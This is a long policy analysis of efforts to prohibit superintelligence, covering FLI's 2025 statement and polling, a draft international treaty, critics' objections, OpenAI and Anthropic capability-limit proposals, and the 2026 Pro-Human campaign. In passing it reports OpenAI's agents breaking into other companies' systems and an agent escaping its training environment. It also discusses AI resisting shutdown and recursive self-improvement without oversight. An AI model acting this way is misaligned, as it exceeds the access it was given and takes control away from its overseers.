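The success of agents doesn't refute Tegmark's claim that tools could provide most of the benefits, because almost no law required companies to try getting them that way. But it does make his plan harder to carry out. In 2023 a government could have restricted autonomous systems without taking away a popular product. Now it would have to deal with millions of customers as well as the companies. US drug regulators faced a similar problem after 1962, when Congress began requiring proof that drugs work. They reviewed thousands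 of drugs already on sale, and were still reviewing them in the 1980s.

It is also unclear which of these agents Tegmark would ban. None of them is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, because they act. The best ones have all three dangerous properties in Aguirre's test. An agent is still a tool by Tegmark's own definition if people can control it, and most agents in 2026 do roughly what their users ask and stop when switched off. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents showed that such control can't be taken for granted, but not that every office assistant is out of control.

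Coding agents are the hardest case. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom identified software development as a task that would be enormously valuable to automate, and warned that the same ability could set off an intelligence explosion. A bank that uses a coding agent to repair its payment system is using a tool by almost any ordinary standard, but an AI company can use the same agent to design the agent's successor, which is the recursive self-improvement that Tegmark wants to forbid. A regulator couldn't determine from a pre-release test which of these jobs the agent would do.

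Tegmark's example of fentanyl suggests a way around this. Hospitals use the drug every day, and the law restricts who may have it and for what purpose. A government could similarly let banks use coding agents but forbid AI companies from using them to redesign AI models without human direction. It would need inspectors inside those companies, because nobody outside can see what the agents are working on.

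## The October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which turned the distinction between tools and superintelligence into a demand that anyone could sign. The demand is a single sentence of 30 words, whereas the pause letter ran to nearly two pages. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to stay in place at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

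In a short introduction, FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and wrote that many leading companies aim to build it within the coming decade. It listed people's concerns, from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction, a word that did not appear in the main text of the 2023 letter. FLI wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone would know this and know that everyone else did too. Tegmark had said in 2023 that worried people kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. A long list of names could make it easier for them to speak up, even if no government acted.

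The two demands differ in almost every respect.

| | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) | *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | No end date |
| Who must act | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refuse | Nobody named, though a prohibition normally needs governments |
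| What would end it | No stated event | Nothing short of scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| Effect on the next model | Stops it | None, unless it might be a superintelligence |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signed this statement, though he had declined to sign the pause letter. He writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he was wrong to welcome the letter in 2023, because people have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about future AI, as if they all wanted to stop at GPT-4. He reads the new demand more narrowly, as saying that nobody should be allowed, under anything like present conditions, to take an action with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. He adds that the statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence for years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly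 affect them yet.

The statement's promoters described it differently. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same release, Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence. Both descriptions are defensible, because a safety requirement acts as a ban until it is met, just as a rule against selling untested medicines bans each medicine until it is tested. The press release also defines superintelligence more loosely than the statement does, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at two-thirds of such tasks and failed at the rest would be a superintelligence under the press release's definition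 but not under the statement's.

### Who signed

Geoffrey Hinton, who had thought the 2023 pause made no sense because China would carry on, signed this time. So did Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari, who had signed the pause letter. The new names came mostly from outside technology. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Other signatories included the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the papal adviser on AI Paolo Benanti, two evangelical leaders, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

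The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That is probably true, and it makes the demand hard to dismiss as the concern of only one party or profession. But the signatories' comments show that they want different things. Bengio spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so for him the prohibition is a step towards building it. Harari called superintelligence completely unnecessary. Fry said that it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, and if he is right, nobody can ever meet the statement's safety condition.

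More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the first day, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The statement's website later showed 71,390 signatures, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The latest figure, from a list of open letters that FLI updated on or after 24 March 2026, is 134,015, more than four times the number who signed the pause letter. Anyone with an email address can sign, so the total is some indication of FLI's reach but a poor measure of public opinion, for which FLI commissioned a poll.

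### The poll

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It weighted the sample to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as designing better AI and outmanoeuvring human organisations. They also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or even weeks, that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

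Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) divides the answers on how to develop such AI into three groups. The firm classed 64 per cent of respondents as "not bought in", meaning they thought that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should do so until it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent were "ambiguous", and 16 per cent were "bought in", meaning they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

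FLI's headline figure of 64 per cent therefore combines two positions. About 30 per cent of all respondents said "never", which goes further than the statement, and about 34 per cent chose the conditional answer, which is close to it. FLI's other headline, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), is that only 5 per cent support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but this counts only those who chose "as quickly as possible". The 11 per cent or so who preferred normal business processes were arguably also endorsing the status quo, since that is how companies were developing AI.

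Tegmark went further when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who hadn't chosen the fastest option, including people with no clear opinion and people content to let companies proceed in the ordinary way. Strictly speaking, most of them didn't ask for a race, but a reader could easily take the figure as support for a ban, which was about 30 points lower.

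Respondents rated a list of risks that included uncontrollable AI and human extinction, and a list of benefits that included ending disease and scarcity. The lists are reasonably balanced, but someone who has just considered extinction may answer more cautiously than someone who hasn't. The option "Only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe" is also easy to like because it mentions no drawbacks. The pollster's report contains no question about what people would give up for a ban, whether they would accept inspections of data centres, or what they would do if China refused to join.

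People also tend to agree with policies that a pollster puts to them one at a time. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the group's most popular approach. Since more than half supported each, some must have supported both. An earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found slightly less support for restricting AI than other polls had, and the researchers thought their more neutral framing might explain the difference. They also estimated that 70 per cent of Americans wanted AI regulated in a similar way to medicines, but that 72 per cent worried about AI little or not at all in daily life, so support for regulation might not decide how people vote.

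The poll counts against a common explanation that people oppose superintelligence because they don't understand AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and 72 per cent of the highest scorers were not bought in, compared with 49 per cent of the lowest scorers.

### How anyone could tell that the conditions were met

The signatories don't say who would declare a scientific consensus. At Asilomar in 2017, FLI adopted principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. A government could survey AI researchers in a similar way, or appoint an international panel like the one that assesses climate science. Either way, it would have to choose which scientists to include. Panel members from AI companies would have an interest in declaring that superintelligence can be built safely, while many safety researchers began their careers believing that this is very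 hard.

Under the statement's wording, scientists would have to agree that developers "will" build superintelligence safely, which is a prediction about developers' conduct as well as their methods. Scientists might agree that a method works and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it. They were far from agreeing on either point. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. A 90 per cent rule would require most of that 38 per cent to change their minds. They would have to do so based on theory and experience with weaker systems, since nobody can test a superintelligence before building one.

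Public buy-in looks easier to measure, because pollsters could repeat FLI's question every year. But it is unclear how far support would have to rise from 16 per cent to count as "strong", or which public counts. FLI surveyed only American adults, while a superintelligence built in California would also affect people in Nigeria. A vote in each country's parliament would be more binding than a poll, but many countries have no free parliament.

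Salesmanship can also shape public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers colleagues saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that people would let them build it. In *Life 3.0*, the Omega Team won strong public support with the help of news channels that it secretly controlled. The statement's additional requirement of scientific consensus gives some protection against this, since a popular system would still have to convince experts. A superintelligence that every expert considered safe would also remain illegal if most people didn't want one.

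On a strict reading, the prohibition must stay in place until both conditions are met, but the signatories don't promise to lift it afterwards.

### What a prohibition could look like

FLI published no draft law with the statement. The most detailed account of what one might involve is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out to describe what the statement's demand would mean in practice. Their draft is stricter than many signatories may have had in mind.

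The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. The authors estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if only those two countries stopped, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. Other countries would therefore have to join or face economic sanctions. In return for joining, they would get security and access to AI infrastructure.

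The agreement would limit the total number of calculations in a training run:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

The upper limit is about a twentieth of the computation that training GPT-4 probably took and a thousandth of the cap Anthony Aguirre had suggested. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose training took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and too high a limit could be fatal.

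Better algorithms make the comparison with GPT-4 less extreme. The number of operations needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. Over the roughly three years between GPT-4's training and the draft, that comes to a factor of at least 27, so a run of 10²⁴ operations could by then have produced a model roughly as good as GPT-4. Expressed as a numerical limit, a prohibition on superintelligence is therefore close to the threshold in the 2023 letter, but it has no end date.

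To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to find existing AI chips, and manufacturers would account for every new one. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about half of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need roughly four years to reach the upper limit, but only about two weeks to reach the lower one. Companies could keep running existing models for customers inside the monitored buildings, and the drafters would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

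Limits on chips would not be enough. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a training run of 10²² operations, which nobody has to report, would in just over four years achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, though they call such a ban controversial and normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could track it through interviews, informants and ordinary intelligence gathering.

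A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions, and members could then "escalate to other means" of stopping it. This wording is milder than Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes, but it doesn't rule them out. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for years, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. They expect this to take decades.

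The authors admit that there is no political will for any of this yet, and propose to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency. National law could go further by keeping a ban in place even if the statement's two conditions were met. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

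### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who had worked on AI policy in the White House, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any policy precise enough to enforce would be less appealing to sign. He also argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that such coordination would require a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", which he considered worse.

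Ball's most unusual objection was to the condition that the prohibition last until superintelligence was proven safe, which looks like a compromise. He told his critics that he would have kept silent if the signatories had said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he couldn't see how existing research would continue while they waited for proof. Kokotajlo was surprised, and guessed that the drafters had included the condition to win over people like Ball. But Ball had a point, because convincing scientists that superintelligence is safe requires studying systems that get steadily closer to it, and a strict prohibition would stop those systems from being developed.

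Several people defended the statement's vagueness. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a movement can first establish that many people care about something and work out plans afterwards. Tegmark compared the proposed ban to the one on child labour, which he said campaigners were right to want before anybody had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

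Ball's answer is good. A legislator can choose 14 or 16 as the minimum age, check it against a birth certificate, and correct the law later if the number was wrong. Nobody can check in advance how intelligent a model will be, and if Tegmark is right about the danger, people may not get the chance to correct a limit that was too high. Any cautious lawmaker would therefore lean towards a low limit, which would affect a lot of useful AI. The details of Scher and colleagues' draft are unpleasant, as Ball predicted. But the draft wouldn't quite create the unchecked power he feared, because the American and Chinese governments would each inspect the other and neither could run the council alone, though smaller countries would have much less protection.

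Tegmark and Ball debated the prohibition in November 2025 on *Doom Debates*, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. Tegmark defended the prohibition as the statement worded it, and Ball rejected it outright. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, they also discussed how dangerous it would be for one country to impose a ban alone, and whether regulation or legal liability would work better.

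Ball agreed with Tegmark that superintelligence was coming. He told Wiblin that some form of it will very likely arrive in under 20 years, and that the use of AI to develop biological weapons is obviously a real threat. But he thinks a democratic government is meant to respond once the public gets upset about something, and he preferred practical, incremental measures. Whether that is enough depends on what the first serious failure looks like. If it resembles a plane crash, governments can investigate and change the rules, as they did for aviation, but Tegmark thinks the first serious failure of a superintelligence may leave no chance to do so.

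### Enforcement and surveillance

The entrepreneur Max Hodak made his remark about "an exhaustive surveillance state" on a panel at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026, in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so "a more blunt intervention" was necessary. He wanted an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for voice models and narrow systems such as AlphaFold. Constantin reported that Hendrycks would let laboratories keep selling access to existing models, and use the time to make them more reliable and help repair critical infrastructure.

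Hodak's objection resembles Tegmark's own in *Life 3.0*, where the ban in the "1984" scenario lasts because officials watch everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would mostly be watching machines. The most capable models need thousands of expensive chips from a handful of manufacturers, and inspectors can check a data centre without reading anyone's email. The United States already inspects nuclear sites, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research without having become a police state.

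This is persuasive for the first few years of a ban, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve. The drafters warn that ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. To keep home computers from becoming dangerous, governments would have to stop the research that improves algorithms. That would mean watching people and their ideas, because secret research needs only a few clever people and some computing time. Hodak's phrase therefore exaggerates what a ban would need in 2027, though perhaps not in 2050.

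Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative is worse for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping power permanently. This argument works better against people who want the race to continue as it is than against those who want liability law, safety standards and competition between several companies, because those measures would spread the power more widely.

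### "Pause to do what?"

When Sanders called for an immediate pause in September 2026, he quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the OpenAI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. Patel promptly objected. He thought that pausing now would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and that anyone who asks for a pause needs to explain clearly what it is for.

Patel would support a pause later, shortly before AI systems begin an intelligence explosion, so that people can make sure those systems are well monitored, aligned, and capable enough to align their successors. He expects a worldwide halt to be hard to sustain, so he thinks people should save it for when it would do the most good. He also warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a pause. If the pause then collapsed, developers could immediately train far larger models, and people would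 have less time to notice problems than if progress had been continuous.

The purpose of the prohibition is to reach a scientific consensus on safety, but the signatories don't explain how stopping development would produce one. During a halt, researchers could study today's models and might learn a great deal about what happens inside them, but they couldn't study the abilities that stronger models would have. Dario Amodei made this objection to the pause proposed in 2023.

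Scher and colleagues disagree with Patel about relying on AI to align its successors. This would require either trustworthy early systems or a way to get honest work out of untrustworthy ones, and they think neither is likely enough to rely on. They also doubt that anyone would recognise the right moment to stop. Developers can't reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains it.

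However, they concede much of Patel's case about accumulating computers. Their plan leaves existing chips in place, so a country that abandoned the agreement could build a superintelligence quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to intervene. The authors rejected this option because people would also lose the AI they already use.

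### A halt that never ends

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people that the danger was real, but he has also warned that a halt could become permanent and lead to deaths. Everyone alive today will die without a drastic advance in medicine, which superintelligence might provide. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, where a patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not forever.

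About 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent those deaths, and only people now alive are counted, then by a rough calculation a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay has to reduce that chance by about 7 points, and a twenty-year delay by about 15. On these assumptions, someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent could not justify waiting longer than about 14 years, even if the wait removed the danger completely, whereas Scher and colleagues are preparing for a delay of decades.

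The assumptions overstate the case for building early, because superintelligence would hardly end all death immediately, and tool AI would save some of the same people in the meantime. If future generations count as well, a delay of a few decades does very little harm compared with extinction. A permanent halt becomes far more serious, though, because it would deprive all those generations of whatever superintelligence could safely have given them.

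It is uncertain whether a ban on superintelligence would become permanent. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever had both a consensus on its safety and strong public support before people developed it. Inspectors and officials whose jobs depend on a ban will seldom recommend ending it, and politicians get more blame for a disaster than for a cure that nobody discovered. But a ban could also collapse, because every government in the coalition would know how much it could gain by leaving. Scher and colleagues worry mainly that their agreement would fail too soon. The biologists who halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s did resume them, but they had needed only months to agree on rules. A ban on superintelligence would last much longer, and some of its supporters, such as Fry, don't expect it to end.

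### OpenAI's graduated limits and Anthropic's reply

By 2026 some of the people building the most advanced AI were asking for limits too. In July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government to help create the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the AI race. FLI welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

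On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that people's control over the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed limits that would rise in steps as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each step. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should make the same commitment.

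They suggested measuring AI progress by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. If it gives the correct token a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were picking at random from four options. A better model generally gives the correct token a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

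Perplexity has an advantage over the limits on computation in Scher and colleagues' draft, because it also falls when developers find better algorithms. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that scores depend on the text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Suppose two models are equally good and each has 50 bits of uncertainty about a passage. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens, it has 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4. If the other uses 20 longer tokens, it has 2.5 bits per token and a perplexity of about 5.7, so it looks worse. Regulators could fix this by measuring uncertainty per character, but they would still need every company to use the same test passages and keep them out of the training data.

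The more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from the later stage. A perplexity limit set in 2023, just beyond GPT-4's score, would have allowed most of that progress.

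Anthropic answered on 4 December, when its chief science officer published the company's own figures. He said he was eager to work on shared measures and that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss alone makes a poor limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and capping it would push them to put more effort into the later stage of training, which loss doesn't measure.

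Like FLI's statement, the proposals would require developers to stop at some point until they can show that going further is safe. The biggest difference is who has to be convinced. Under the statement, developers need the agreement of scientists in general and of the public. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But as Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. They suggested only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

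In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits, which is a little harsh. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, "at a real competitive cost". A company that has done this once might do it again, and would find stopping easier if its rivals had promised to stop at the same point. But without an inspector, each company would have to judge its own safeguards when it has the most to lose by stopping. Altman and Brockman also propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, so a developer could satisfy all of them and still build what the signatories of FLI's statement want to prohibit.

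## The Pro-Human campaign of 2026 and its political allies

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought allies who could persuade governments to inspect AI companies without the companies' consent, which only governments can do. Many of the allies it found were better known for other causes than for opposing superintelligence. FLI calls these allies the pro-human movement.

### The Declaration

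The movement's common platform is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles. Hardin (2026) writes in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the coalition drafted it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The meeting took place from 26 to 28 January, and FLI published the list on 4 March.

Most of the principles concern how companies treat people. Under them, chatbots should identify themselves as machines and should not make their users dependent on them. People should be able to delete their personal data from training sets. An AI that gives medical, legal or financial advice should owe its user the same loyalty that a human professional owes a client. AI companies should get no government bailouts, AI systems should never become legal persons, and executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic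 harm.

Only one principle mentions superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development "can be done safely and controllably". The October 2025 statement used "will be done". The new condition is easier to meet because it doesn't depend on how developers would behave.

Another principle is stricter than the 2025 statement. It would ban the design of any AI system that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown, and no consensus or vote would lift the ban. Tegmark expects superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement, so a government that enforced this principle alone would block the route that worries him most.

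The endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The religious endorsers include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Megan Garcia, who sued the company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the parents' group Parents RISE! also signed. The safety organisations include ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode. Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who had all signed the 2025 statement, endorsed this one too, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

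The full list of organisations on the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* website also includes a river club and a home builder, and it lists several names twice, so its length means little. The unions matter much more because they have members, money and lobbyists of their own. But endorsers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and even so, the Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, added a note that the parts on liability and competition needed more work. A teachers' union can endorse the Declaration for what it says about children without ever lobbying for a ban on superintelligence.

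### Children, jobs and families

The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the Declaration. Accepting the extinction argument requires believing that AGI is coming, that superintelligence will follow, and that people will fail to control it. A mother whose child has come to harm after months of talking to a chatbot can testify before a legislature without believing any of that, and a doctor can support her testimony. The appeal to jobs gives unions a reason to join, and the appeal to family gives churches one. The appeal to self-government is closest to FLI's 2023 letter, whose signatories objected to "unelected tech leaders" making decisions for everyone.

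FLI also had polling reasons to lead with these subjects. In a March survey of 1,004 likely voters, 77 per cent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. The poll results for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* show that 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence and 9 per cent disagreed. But this poll had the same weakness as FLI's 2025 poll, since it put the proposals to people one at a time.

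The best argument that the campaign dilutes Tegmark's message is that its most popular measures would do little to prevent superintelligence. A company could label everything its chatbot writes, keep children away from it and pass every test for suicidal thoughts, all while using an unreleased model to design its successor. A law that protects customers wouldn't affect the unreleased model, because that model has no customers.

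Tegmark answers that a popular first law on testing can be extended later. American drug law grew this way. Congress dealt with false labels in 1906. After a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, it responded in 1938 by requiring proof of safety, and in 1962 it required proof that drugs work. But that took 56 years, and Tegmark thinks people have much less time with AI and may not survive the first disaster.

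The Declaration addresses some of the complaints that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made about the 2023 letter, because most of the Declaration's principles concern harms that AI is already causing or could cause soon. But it doesn't mention discrimination, one of their main concerns. Except for a rule that AI must not control weapons of mass destruction, it also leaves out autonomous weapons, which Tegmark had campaigned against for years. The list had to leave some things out so that both Bannon and Nader could endorse it.

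### Florida

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, spent months asking his legislature for an "AI Bill of Rights". Under the bill, parents could control their children's dealings with chatbots, and companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a machine. The state Senate passed it 35 to 2 on 4 March, the day FLI published the Declaration.

Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, appeared with DeSantis at the state Capitol two days later, according to WUSF's *Gov. DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026). Tegmark said lawmakers should treat AI companies like a restaurant in Tallahassee, which can't sell a sandwich until an inspector has checked the kitchen. Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher, described chatbots having sexualised and violent conversations with children. DeSantis came closer to Tegmark's older worries when he said people shouldn't build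 technology that would "supplant us as human beings".

By then the bill was already in trouble. The House version never received a hearing, and the Speaker, Daniel Perez, said the federal government should deal with AI. President Trump held the same view and had told states not to write their own rules. His administration contacted Perez about the bill, according to a Daily Signal report cited by News From The States. DeSantis tried again in a special session at the end of April. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 1 (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026), but the House rejected it again (Axios, *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills*, 2026).

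On 9 March, DeSantis told state agencies to work with FLI on two projects, which he could do without the legislature (Hardin, 2026, *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner*). One is a course that teaches crisis counsellors to recognise when a chatbot has contributed to a patient's distress. The other is a form on which parents, teachers and other members of the public can report harm from AI products. FLI clearly has influence on both projects because it is helping to produce them. The form should turn up cases that lawmakers can investigate, but it can't measure how common such harm is, because only people who believe an AI has hurt someone will fill it in.

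FLI can claim much less credit for the votes. The Senate had passed the bill before Tegmark arrived, and his visit didn't persuade the House. The only large AI-related measure DeSantis signed, on 7 May, regulates the electricity use, water use and permitting of big data centres, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). It may slow some construction, but it has no rules on chatbots or superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that other Republican-led states were also failing to pass AI bills that spring while the White House pressed for a national standard.

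### Advertisements in five states

Around the time it published the Declaration, FLI began an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human", with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin writes that the campaign was meant to take the debate out of Washington and Silicon Valley, and was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states were due to elect a senator in November. As an American charity, FLI may not campaign for or against candidates, but its advertisements could make it harder for them to avoid the subject of AI.

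The five states have about 30 million people, so the full budget comes to roughly 26 cents per person. The AI industry had much more to spend. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

### The Assembly in Washington

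In mid-September, several hundred people attended the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI hosted in Washington. The main speakers were Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," Sanders said (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and he called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their summit the following week that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

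Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and wanted Trump to act by executive order. He also wanted the United States to cut China off from American-made chips.

The allies disagree about how to stop the race, which is a more serious problem for the alliance than their disagreement about most other things. People who can't agree about taxes or abortion can still pass a law on seat belts. Sanders's plan needs China's consent, while Bannon's aims to weaken China. The United States could combine the two by offering to relax its chip controls in return for a treaty, but a politician who supports the controls because they keep China behind would have no reason to trade them away. Bannon's plan also depends on Trump, who has called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax". Even if Trump signed an order, it could be revoked as easily as he revoked President Biden's executive order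 on AI.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill with the same two aims earlier that month, so the Assembly didn't change Sanders's mind. Tegmark may have had more effect on other senators the week before, when he and Geoffrey Hinton spoke at a briefing Sanders held on AI dangers. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, but nothing connects her decision to the event, and she had other reasons to speak up that month, including the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

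### The United Nations in September

A week later AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei then briefed the Security Council and asked for international cooperation.

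Aguirre called this groundswell inspiring and urged every country to act at once. He wanted governments to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives if the harm is significant. He also wanted them to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, and to bar companies from their markets if they can't meet basic safety requirements. On 28 September, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to a joint statement by heads of state with a call to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

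Aguirre's market rule is the most practical of these for a country without a leading AI company. Norway can't order an American laboratory to stop training a model, but it can stop the laboratory from selling the model to Norwegians. A Norwegian rule alone would not cost a company enough to change its plans, but a rule in a market as large as the European Union's could.

FLI was responding to these events and doesn't claim to have caused them. By its own account, the scientific panel's warning followed the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face. That incident explains the mood in New York better than anything FLI did in 2026, though years of campaigning may have given politicians some of the words they used.

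### The Pope

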